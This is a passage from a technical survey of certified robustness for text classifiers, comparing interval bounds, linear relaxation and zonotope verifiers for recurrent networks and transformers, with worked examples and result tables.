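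Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. Their IBP baseline is therefore near 67.6%, well below the 76.73% that Wang and colleagues obtained by tuning IBP. Wang and colleagues' trained embeddings reached 84.78% two years earlier, so Bouri and Saoud's result does not improve on interval methods, as far as one can compare results across papers.

The follow-up, *S-GBT*, adds a bound $\mathcal{T}$ on second derivatives, which describe how quickly the network's sensitivity itself changes. It reports 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4 points above the first-derivative method. Its guarantee allows output $i$ to move by

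$$\sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

The first sum equals the earlier bound and the second is never negative, so for a given network the new bound cannot be tighter than the old one. A second-order bound can improve on a first-order one if its first term uses the derivative at the original text, but the first term here uses $\mathcal{M}$, which is a worst case over all inputs. Any gain must come from training, where penalising second derivatives may produce a smoother network that is easier to certify.

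## How much tighter are convex relaxations, and does tightness help?

Interval bounds reduce each unit to two numbers before the next layer uses it, which discards information about how the units vary together. Linear relaxation, the most common convex relaxation, bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier units, rewrites these functions layer by layer until they contain only the input, and computes numerical bounds last.

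### Substituting back to the input

In the two-input network of the previous section, interval propagation gave a range of $[-1, 7]$ for the margin. Backward substitution replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the margin with their definitions, so $x_2$ cancels and the method finds the exact range, $[1, 5]$. The method is exact at any depth as long as every layer is affine, so it also finds the true range for the ten-layer version, where the interval range was 32 times too wide.

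Activation functions are not linear, so the method encloses each of them between two lines. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.75z + 0.75 \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, 0 and 3. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. The area between the lines is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1, compared with 12 for the rectangle that intervals use. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that includes zero, the areas are $(u^2 + u|l|)/2$ for slope 0 and $(l^2 + u|l|)/2$ for slope 1. A common rule is therefore to use slope 1 when $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise.

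A small network with one ReLU shows the effect. Let $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1) - x_1$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, so that the ReLU's input has exactly the range $[-1, 3]$. Substituting the lines gives

$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2 + 1) - x_1 = x_2 + 1 \ge 0,$$

$$y \le 0.75(x_1 + x_2 + 1) + 0.75 - x_1 = -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 1.5 \le 2.5.$$

The true range is $[0, 2]$. Linear relaxation gives $[0, 2.5]$, and intervals give $[-1, 4]$. If the ReLU's lower line had slope 0 instead of 1, the lower bound would have been −1, no better than with intervals. The gain comes entirely from the cancellation of $x_1$. For the ReLU on its own, the line with slope 1 is worse than an interval, because it allows an output of −1 and a ReLU's output is never below 0.

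When a later layer multiplies a unit by a negative weight, the upper and lower lines swap roles, since a lower bound on $-2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ requires an upper bound on $\text{ReLU}(z)$. Drawing the lines for each unit requires a range for its input $z$. The method computes these ranges layer by layer with the same backward substitution, which makes it much slower than a single interval pass.

At the input there remains a linear function $a \cdot x + b$, and the last step finds its smallest value over the perturbation set. For an embedding ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ this value is

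$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \lVert a \rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p$ is the norm of the ball. For a synonym list no box or ball is necessary. A linear function adds up separate contributions from the words, so one can pick the worst permitted word at each position. The unit $3x_1 - x_2$ gets the range $[1, 2]$ for "good" and "fine", where the box gave $[-1, 4]$. If the attacker may make only $\delta$ swaps, one adds up the $\delta$ most damaging ones. In the previous section's example of ten words, one with an effect of 5 and nine with an effect of 1, three swaps then raise the unit by 7, the true maximum. The simplex gave 15 and the box 14.

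*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) generalised this procedure to any network that can be written as a graph of elementary operations. Their open-source library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically, and researchers can use it to certify and train text classifiers against a limited number of synonym swaps.

### Recurrent and convolutional networks

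An LSTM multiplies the outputs of two activation functions. Each product depends on two variables, so it needs upper and lower planes rather than lines. *POPQORN* (2019) extended linear bounds to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, which are a simpler relative of LSTMs. It searches for the planes by gradient descent, which is slow when a network contains many products.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, computed lower and upper bounds on the maximal safe radius, which is the distance in embedding space from a text to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. The radius cannot be computed exactly for realistic networks. For the lower bound, they used linear relaxation to find a radius within which no vector changes the label, applying *POPQORN* to LSTMs and a related tool, CNN-Cert,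 to convolutional networks. For the upper bound, a tree search tries replacing one word, then two, and so on, with candidates from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words that fit the grammar. If a replacement flips the label, the maximal safe radius is no larger than the distance to the altered text.

They trained more than 20 classifiers, including three-layer CNNs and LSTMs with 256 hidden units, and cut texts to between 14 and 100 words depending on the dataset. For some IMDB reviews, the CNN's certified radius was larger than the whole embedding space, so replacing a single word with any other word, related or not, cannot change the label. This certifies robustness for the any-$k$-words set with $k = 1$, although the proof uses only balls. These CNNs used embeddings that were trained together with the classifier and capture little beyond whether a word is favourable.

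Other texts were fragile. For example, replacing "U.S." with "China" in a science and technology item from AG News changed the classifier's label to world news. Robustness also tended to fall as the number of embedding coordinates grew.

### Products and softmax in a transformer

In each layer of a transformer, every word's representation draws on all the others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every word. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values with these weights. When an attacker changes a word, both factors in many of these products can change at once.

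Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for such networks. For a product $xy$ with $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, they use the planes

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Both planes come from expanding nonnegative products, $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ for the lower plane and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ for the upper one. These formulas give the planes directly, so no search is needed. Softmax is bounded in stages, with separate linear bounds for the exponentials, the reciprocal of their sum, and the product of the two.

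Full backward substitution needs a lot of computation here because it traces every position back to every other position, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues instead carry the linear bounds forward through the attention layers, as functions of the perturbed words only, and substitute backwards everywhere else. On a reduced Yelp model with $\ell_2$ balls, full backward substitution certified an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds. The combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, while carrying the bounds forward through every layer certified only 0.599 in 12 seconds.

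The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch, that represented each word with 256 numbers. Transformers normally divide by the standard deviation when they rescale these representations. Shi and colleagues removed that division to make verification easier, and accuracy hardly changed. The table gives average $\ell_2$ radii over ten correctly classified test sentences, with one word perturbed at a time. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that flips the label.

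| Dataset and layers | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

At three layers, the linear radii are more than a hundred million times larger than the interval radii. This comparison puts the interval method at a disadvantage because none of these networks had certified training. The interval radii are identical for all three norms, as expected if the method replaces the ball with a box at the start.

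Linear relaxation also loosens with depth. The nearest harmful word stays at roughly the same distance, but the certified radius on Yelp falls from 48% of that distance to 7%. Not all of this gap is looseness, because the last column covers only real words. A vector that matches no word may flip the label at a shorter distance from the original text, and then no sound method could certify as far as the nearest harmful word.

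Perturbing two words reduces the radii further, to averages of 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST at three layers, for sentences of at most 16 words. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

The certified radii also indicate how important each word is, since altering a word with a small radius might change the prediction. Shi and colleagues used the radii to pick the least important word in each of 100 SST sentences, then looked up how far human annotators had rated it from neutral on a scale from 0 to 2. These words averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the words that the usual gradient method picked as least important.

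### Tighter bounds on softmax

Errors accumulate when every stage of softmax is bounded linearly. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, keep curved bounds through the intermediate stages. A method that needs linear bounds can replace the final curve with a tangent plane, so it linearises only once. One version of their bounds goes through exponentials and a reciprocal, as earlier methods did. Another bounds the logarithm of softmax and exponentiates the result.

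Take two scores whose difference can be anything from −2 to 2. When the scores are equal, each word's weight is 0.5. The table shows what the formulas give for one weight at that point.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over the whole range | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Linear at every stage | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curved, through the reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curved, through the logarithm | 0.32 | 0.67 |

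The linear upper bound is looser than the largest value the weight can take. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the reciprocal one, and the reciprocal one at least as tight as the linear one. They prove the same order for the lower bounds only when there are two scores. With more scores, the logarithmic lower bound is usually, but not always, the tightest.

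The improvement on text was small. For an SST-2 transformer with 74% clean accuracy, certified accuracy in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.16 rose from 26.4% with the old bounds to 28.2% with the best new ones. At radius 0.02, every version certified 68.8%. The new bounds helped far more on attention networks that classify handwritten digits, where certified accuracy in one setting rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. Those networks were adversarially trained and took images as input, so the two results are hard to compare. The bounds on products, which Wei and colleagues did not change, may have caused most of the looseness in the text model.

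*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) drops the stages and bounds softmax by a plane in all its scores at once. Extending earlier rules directly would require distinguishing up to $3^n$ cases for $n$ words. *GaLileo* avoids this by using the fact that a word's weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its lower plane starts from the corner of the input range where the weight is smallest, and the method computes the plane's slope in each direction separately.

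They tested models with up to 12 layers and 512 numbers per word, the deepest in this line of work. With three layers on SST, the radii were at most 9% larger than with Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers on Yelp, the average radius was up to 2.91 times larger in their printed results, although the figure in the abstract is 3.24. Running times were about the same. They also perturbed up to five words together. The average $\ell_2$ radius of a three-layer SST model fell from 0.149 with two words perturbed to 0.047 with five.

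The slope formula can give invalid bounds, however. If one score ranges from 0 to 2 and another from −2 to 0, the weight on the first is smallest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. The printed formula gives a slope of 0.19 per unit in each direction, so its lower bound at the opposite corner, where the scores are 2 and −2, is $0.5 + 4 \times 0.19 = 1.26$. The true weight there is 0.98, and no weight can exceed 1. The upper plane fails in the mirror-image case. The proof wrongly assumes that the effects of the separate scores add up. Unless the program behind the experiments differs from the formula, the larger radii may not be valid certificates.

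### Tighter bounds on products

Shi and colleagues' planes for a product touch the true surface along two edges of the input range. A second pair of planes touches it along the other two edges, and which pair works better depends on the network. Suppose both factors equal $t$, which lies between −1 and 1, so the product is $t^2$ and never negative. One lower plane becomes $-2t - 1$ and the other $2t - 1$, and each can fall to −3, whereas intervals give a lower bound of −1. Averaging the two planes also gives −1, because the $t$ terms cancel.

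Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, let each product use its own mixture of the two planes. Earlier work judged whether a bound was optimal by its average distance from the true surface, but this distance is the same for every mixture. Whether verification succeeds depends on the error at the attacker's best input. They therefore adjust the mixtures by gradient descent, separately for each text, to raise the lower bound on the margin. Every mixture gives a valid bound, so the certificate is correct even if the descent stops early.

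They also derived curved bounds for products, which are on average a third closer to the surface than the planes are. Tangent planes to these curved bounds usually certified smaller radii than the mixtures did, which is further evidence that average tightness is a poor guide to certified radius.

The models had at most three layers and 256 numbers per word, as in 2020. Mixtures enlarged the average certified radius by between 0.3% and about 10%, depending on dataset, depth and norm. One query on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with mixtures, compared with 21 with fixed planes. Finding a radius takes about 15 queries, so certifying one word in one sentence can take 25 minutes.

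A few months later, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reached the same mixtures by another route. The larger of the two lower planes is a tighter bound than either, but it has a crease where they meet. They write it as

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \text{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1)$$

and replace the ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$, which gives $(1 - \alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2$. Choosing the mixture is then the familiar problem of choosing a slope for a ReLU.

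One of their two versions picks slope 0 or 1 by the area rule. As they state it, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. If the range of $L_2 - L_1$ is computed from the separate ranges of the two factors, its ends are always equal and opposite, so both slopes leave the same area. The improvements they report for this version, up to 1.8 times, must come from tighter ranges or from how the program breaks ties. Their other version optimises the slopes and does not depend on the rule.

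Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten models, with one perturbed word and the $\ell_1$ norm. The models included TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer relative of BERT, and the largest were six-layer transformers that represent each word with 512 numbers. Optimising the slopes gave certified radii up to 3.6 times those of Shi and colleagues on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT, but made little difference on one-layer models. The 3.6 and 2.7 figures are the best results on individual tasks, so they do not contradict the average gains of at most 10% that Huang, Wei and colleagues found on shallower models. No experiment has yet run Liu and colleagues' program and Huang, Wei and colleagues' program on the same models.

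| Work | What it changed | Largest text model | Reported gain over earlier linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2020) | first verifier for transformers | 3 layers, width 256 | none to compare with |
| Wei and colleagues (2023) | curved softmax bounds | SST-2 transformer, 74% accurate | up to 2.2 points of certified accuracy |
| *GaLileo* (2024) | softmax in one step | 12 layers, width 512 | average radius up to 2.91 times as large, soundness in doubt |
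| Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) | adjustable planes for products | 3 layers, width 256 | average radius up to 10% larger |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | the same planes, as a ReLU problem | 6 layers, width 512; TinyBERT | radius up to 3.6 times as large on single tasks |

### Splitting into cases

When a relaxation is inconclusive, branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. In the network $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1) - x_1$, linear relaxation gave an upper bound of 2.5, but the true maximum is 2. Splitting on the sign of the ReLU's input gives two cases. If the input is positive, the ReLU returns it unchanged and $y = x_2 + 1$, which is at most 2. If it is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y = -x_1$, which is at most 1. Neither case needs a relaxation, and the larger bound, 2, is exact.

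A verifier bounds each case, discards those it can certify and splits the rest again. For a ReLU network this eventually decides every query, so the method is complete, but $k$ undecided units can produce $2^k$ cases. Splitting the input range of a softmax or a product makes each piece flatter, but the pieces are still curved. The transformer verifiers described above do not split into cases, although Liu and colleagues hope that writing product bounds with ReLUs will let others apply such techniques.

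### Training with tighter bounds

All these gains are for networks that were not trained for certification, and there is less to gain after certified training. On IMDB, the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' interval-trained CNN was within a point of its accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy on those reviews by at most a point. A tighter method could still help if using it during training produced a better network. Transformers are the obvious candidates, because interval bounds become very loose in attention layers.

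Linear bounds are differentiable almost everywhere, so a model can be trained to minimise the computed worst-case loss, as with intervals. Xu and colleagues trained transformers and large image networks this way. They reduced the computation by treating the loss as one more operation in the graph and bounding it directly, instead of bounding every pair of labels separately. The saving matters most for tasks with many labels, such as classifying images into hundreds of categories.

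Training with a tighter relaxation often produces a network with lower certified accuracy than training with intervals. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) traces this to two properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. The area rule for ReLUs, for example, gives discontinuous bounds. If a unit's range is $[-1, 0.99]$, the lower line has slope 0 and equals 0 when the input is −1. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range to $[-1, 1.01]$, the slope becomes 1 and the line drops to −1 at the same point. The computed loss jumps, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. CROWN, the 2018 algorithm that Shi and colleagues extended to transformers, sets its slopes adaptively and had more such jumps than the other relaxations in the comparison.

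A bound can also be continuous but so sensitive to the weights that gradient steps become unreliable. DeepZ, a zonotope method, was tight and continuous but became highly sensitive very early in training and trained poorly. Interval rules involve no choice of slope, so a small change in the weights cannot make them switch from one linear bound to another. These measurements come from networks that classify handwritten digits, so they make the explanation plausible for text but do not test it there.

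Another method with "convex" in its description gives no certificate. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) uses the convex hull of a word's permitted substitutes, meaning every weighted average of their embeddings. For "good" at (1, 2) and "fine" at (2, 4), the hull is the straight line between them, whereas the box also contains (1, 4). During training, a gradient-based search looks for a damaging point in the hull, and the network learns to classify it correctly. This is adversarial training, which does not bound the network's output over the whole hull. A linear relaxation could use the same hull without loosening the bounds, because a linear function reaches its smallest value over a hull at one of the actual words.

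## What do zonotopes add for recurrent networks and transformers?

Zonotope methods go forwards through a network once, as interval methods do, but they also keep track of how units vary together. A zonotope is a set of vectors written as a centre plus noise symbols:

$$z = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \in [-1, 1].$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and all the units in the network share the same symbols. A unit's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

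For "good" at (1, 2) and "fine" at (2, 4), one symbol is enough. The zonotope $(1.5, 3) + (0.5, 1)\,\epsilon$ is the line segment between the two words, with "good" at $\epsilon = -1$ and "fine" at $\epsilon = 1$. The unit $3x_1 - x_2$ becomes $1.5 + 0.5\epsilon$, which has range $[1, 2]$, compared with $[-1, 4]$ for the box. A box is a zonotope with a separate symbol for each coordinate, so a longer synonym list can start from the same box as in interval propagation.

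### Sums, activations and products

An affine layer transforms the centre and the coefficients without losing precision. In the two-input network from the section on intervals, $h_1 = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ and $h_2 = \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$, so the margin is $3 + 2\epsilon_1$ and its exact range is $[1, 5]$.

Activation functions need an approximation. The method encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the lines are $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$, so the output is

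$$0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

The lines must be parallel because both bounds use the same coefficients for the old symbols. Linear relaxation allows the lines to have different slopes, so the lower line can be better. On the earlier example $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1) - x_1$, the zonotope gives $[-0.25, 2.5]$, slightly looser than linear relaxation's $[0, 2.5]$.

Zonotopes do better on products, which attention layers compute in large numbers. Suppose one factor is $2 + \epsilon$ and the other $2 - \epsilon$. Both lie between 1 and 3, so intervals give the product the range $[1, 9]$. Multiplying out gives

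$$(2 + \epsilon)(2 - \epsilon) = 4 + 2\epsilon - 2\epsilon - \epsilon^2 = 4 - \epsilon^2.$$

The linear terms cancel, so only $\epsilon^2$ needs a bound. Since $\epsilon^2$ lies between 0 and 1, the product lies in $[3, 4]$, which the zonotope stores as $3.5 + 0.5\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$. The table compares ways of bounding this product, including the planes Shi and colleagues use for transformers and the adjustable mixtures of Huang, Wei and colleagues.

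| Method | Range for $(2+\epsilon)(2-\epsilon)$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | $[1, 9]$ |
| One fixed pair of planes | $[3, 7]$ |
| Best mixture of planes | $[3, 5]$ |
| Zonotope, with $\epsilon^2$ bounded by $[-1, 1]$ | $[3, 5]$ |
| Zonotope, with $\epsilon^2$ bounded by $[0, 1]$ | $[3, 4]$ |

When the factors share no symbols, nothing cancels and the zonotope can give looser bounds than intervals. The product $(2 + \epsilon_1)(2 + \epsilon_2)$ equals $4 + 2\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2 + \epsilon_1\epsilon_2$. Bounding the $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ term separately gives $[-1, 9]$, while interval arithmetic gives the true range, $[1, 9]$.

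### Recurrent networks and toxic comments

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applies zonotopes to plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. A plain recurrent network passes its state through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, after every word. Cert-RNN encloses tanh between two parallel lines. Their slope is that of the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over the range of possible inputs. DeepZ, an older zonotope method, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at those endpoints.

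For inputs between −1 and 1, the new symbol's coefficient is 0.08 with the first rule and 0.34 with DeepZ's. The smaller coefficient means the first rule loses less information about how the unit depends on the input. But the first rule gives a wider output range, ±0.84 compared with DeepZ's ±0.76, which is the true range of tanh on these inputs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the new coefficient doesn't always give the smallest range.

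LSTMs also multiply a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) by a tanh. Bounding the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately introduces three errors. Du and colleagues bound the surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ directly between two parallel planes, which adds a single symbol. The formula for the planes has nine cases, depending on the signs of the ranges of $x$ and $y$. Before choosing the planes, the method replaces the joint region of $x$ and $y$ with a rectangle, so this step ignores any correlation between the two factors.

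They measured the benefit on handwritten digits, each given to the network in one or more pieces. The table gives the average $\ell_\infty$ radius and the reported running time for LSTMs with 32 hidden units. POPQORN is the linear relaxation method that searches for its planes by gradient descent.

| Method | Whole digit at once | Digit in seven pieces |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | 0.0152, 47 minutes | 0.0054, 1,523 minutes |
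| Zonotope, separate bounds | 0.0132, 0.9 minutes | 0.0031, 21 minutes |
| Zonotope, joint bound | 0.0187, 2.7 minutes | 0.0056, 91 minutes |

The zonotope with separate bounds certifies smaller radii than POPQORN, so tracking shared symbols was not enough to beat linear relaxation here. Using the joint bound instead gives larger radii than POPQORN. This advantage falls from 23% to 4% as the sequence gets longer, but the method remains about 17 times faster.

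The gains were larger for plain recurrent networks on text. Du and colleagues trained classifiers to rate film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and to detect toxic comments and malicious web addresses. The network reads the web addresses character by character. They merged the six labels in the toxic comment dataset, including threats, insults and identity hate, into one. They perturbed one word or character at a time, took the smallest radius in each text, and averaged over 1,000 correctly classified texts. Each cell gives the average radius and the running time.

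| Task | Plain network, POPQORN | Plain network, zonotope | LSTM, zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0091, 22 hours | 0.0207, 0.7 hours | 0.0080, 41 hours |
| Toxic comments | 0.0190, 35 hours | 0.0332, 1.6 hours | 0.0117, 65 hours |
| Web addresses | 0.0282, 49 hours | 0.0361, 4 hours | 0.0097, 164 hours |

POPQORN has no LSTM results in the table because it needed more than 24 hours for a single word. The LSTMs were more accurate than the plain networks on all three tasks, but their certified radii were less than half as large. Du and colleagues suspect that errors from the products build up at each step. The radii alone can't show whether the LSTMs are more fragile or only harder to verify.

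Du and colleagues also used the radii to find the words a toxic label depends on. In the comment beginning "this is a stupid idea", the word "stupid" had the smallest radius, 0.0178. But the harmless word "this" had almost the same radius, 0.0183, and the last word, "page", had 0.0564. In all five printed examples, the radii tend to grow towards the end of the comment. Errors from an early word pass through more steps before they reach the output, so a small radius may partly reflect the word's position rather than its importance.

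Using these bounds for certified training brought little improvement. On toxic comments, the average radius was 0.0436, compared with 0.0428 for a network trained with ordinary interval bounds.

### When every word can change

A separate certificate for each word does not cover changes to several words at once, which attackers usually make. Suppose the margin is 1 and changing either of two words can lower it by 0.6. Each change alone leaves a margin of 0.4, but both together bring it to −0.2 and flip the label.

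Letting all the inputs vary greatly reduces the certified radius in longer sequences. When Du and colleagues perturbed every piece of a handwritten digit instead of one, the average radius of a plain network fell from 0.0157 to 0.0126 with two pieces, and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 with fourteen.

Some of this decrease is unavoidable, since a larger perturbation set contains more harmful inputs. The rest comes from looser bounds. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *RNN-Guard* that a short piece of a curve is closer to a straight line than a long one. The parallel lines that bound tanh are 0.08 apart for inputs between 0 and 1 and 0.28 apart for inputs between 0 and 2, so doubling the input range more than triples the gap. In a recurrent network, each perturbed word widens the range of the state, which loosens the bounds on the next tanh and widens the range further.

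Their remedy is a set that they call an InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes:

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathcal{Z}_m \cap \mathcal{Z}_s.$$

The main zonotope $\mathcal{Z}_m$ records how the variables depend on one another, and the support zonotope $\mathcal{Z}_s$ narrows its range. To bound a unit, the method computes the unit's range in both zonotopes, then takes the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

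The tanh example shows why a second set helps. For inputs between −1 and 1, the two closest parallel lines keep most of the information about the input but allow outputs up to ±0.84. A box around the same outputs keeps none of that information but has the correct range, ±0.76. Intersecting the two sets keeps the information from the lines and the range from the box, so the next activation starts from the narrower range.

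Zhang, Du and colleagues certify plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs in an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the embedding of every word. Certified accuracy was up to 2.18 times higher with an InterZono than with an ordinary zonotope, and they prove that the running time grows at the same rate for both. Training with the method raised certified accuracy against changes to every word by 15.47 to 67.65 percentage points over other training methods. Some of those methods were designed for changes to only one word, so part of the difference comes from training for the same kind of change that is being certified.

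### Transformers

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built a verifier called DeepT for attention networks. Its main new component is the multi-norm zonotope. An ordinary zonotope with one symbol per coordinate describes an $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly, but it can only enclose an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball in a much larger box. A multi-norm zonotope adds a group of symbols with a joint limit:

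$$x = c + A\phi + B\epsilon, \qquad \lVert \phi \rVert_p \le 1, \quad \epsilon_j \in [-1, 1].$$

The symbols in $\phi$ describe the original ball, and the ordinary symbols in $\epsilon$ describe approximation errors. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the rows of coefficients for unit $i$, the unit's range is

$$c_i \pm \big(\lVert A_i \rVert_q + \lVert B_i \rVert_1\big), \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

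Suppose a unit adds up 100 embedding coordinates and the ball has radius $r$. The sum can change by up to $r$ in the $\ell_1$ ball and $10r$ in the $\ell_2$ ball, but by up to $100r$ in the box that encloses either ball. Affine layers still add no approximation error, so the ball's joint limit on the coordinates continues to help deep inside the network.

Attention scores are dot products, sums of products between the coordinates of a query and a key. Multiplying two zonotopes gives a constant, linear terms that the result keeps exactly, and a remainder with products of symbols. For factors $a_0 + \sum_i a_i\epsilon_i$ and $b_0 + \sum_i b_i\epsilon_i$, the remainder is

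$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \epsilon_i \epsilon_j.$$

A quick bound on its size is $\big(\sum_i |a_i|\big)\big(\sum_j |b_j|\big)$. A tighter bound treats each pair of symbols separately and uses the fact that squares are never negative. With 1,000 symbols, the quick bound sums 2,000 numbers, while the tighter one involves 500,500 different products. For symbols under a joint $\ell_2$ limit, the quick bound uses the $\ell_2$ norms of the coefficients instead of the sums of their absolute values.

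Adding up the products in a dot product before bounding the remainder also tightens the bound. If the query is $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and the key is $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon \in [-1, 1]$, the dot product is $\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^2 = 0$. Bounding the two products separately gives $[0, 1]$ and $[-1, 0]$, which add up to $[-1, 1]$.

For softmax, a zonotope benefits from writing the weight on word $i$ in terms of differences between the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

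$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j - s_i}}.$$

Symbols that raise all the scores equally cancel in the differences. If $s_1 = 1 + \epsilon$ and $s_2 = \epsilon$, the difference is always 1 and the first weight is always 0.73. Separate intervals for the scores would allow any weight between 0.27 and 0.95. The exponentials and the reciprocal are functions of one variable, so parallel lines can enclose them as they do tanh.

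Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT scaled well and certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of the state of the art. The leading method at the time was Shi and colleagues' linear relaxation. On Shi and colleagues' three-layer models, however, the nearest harmful word is close enough that no sound method could certify more than about 15 times the average radius from linear relaxation for Yelp, or 3.4 times for SST. The 28-fold gain must therefore come from networks on which linear relaxation is much looser, most plausibly deeper ones.

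The linear methods have improved since then, but Liu and colleagues tested theirs on other models, so the published gains do not show which method is tighter today.

Bonaert and colleagues also certified transformers on long sequences in which every word can be replaced by any of its synonyms, which they describe as the first such result. Earlier linear relaxation methods for text had limited the number of swaps. DeepT certified a large share of these sequences, and checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certifying them with DeepT. That ratio implies that the sequences had far fewer combinations than the median IMDB review, which has 10³¹. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that DeepT and Shi and colleagues' method can represent word substitutions as changes to embeddings, but can't represent insertions or deletions this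 way.

### What happens as depth grows

Every approximated operation adds an error symbol. For a 16-word text, a transformer with four attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) per layer computes 1,024 attention scores in each layer, so the dot products alone can add 1,024 symbols. If the transformer represents each word with 256 numbers, each symbol needs a coefficient for each of the text's 4,096 numbers, so the 1,024 symbols need about four million coefficients. The next layer adds more symbols, and its dot products multiply the old ones with one another.

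To limit memory use, a verifier can keep the symbols with the largest coefficients and replace the rest with one fresh symbol per coordinate. This is sound but loses the correlations carried by the replaced symbols. For example, if two units both equal $\epsilon_1 + 0.1\epsilon_2$, their difference is zero. Once $0.1\epsilon_2$ is replaced with a separate symbol for each unit, the verifier can only bound the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Replacing every symbol this way would reduce the zonotope to a box.

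Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how quickly errors can grow. They used polynomial zonotopes, which keep terms such as $\epsilon^2$ instead of immediately replacing them with new symbols. They also tested a constrained version, which uses facts such as attention weights adding up to 1. For example, if three weights lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$, the lower ends already add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The intervals alone would also allow the first two weights to be equal. The table shows the average width of the output bounds for a small two-layer transformer at different radii of the $\ell_\infty$ ball around its input.

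| Method | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.8 | 72.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.88 | 7.6 | 127.5 | 2,767 |
| With constraints | 0.49 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

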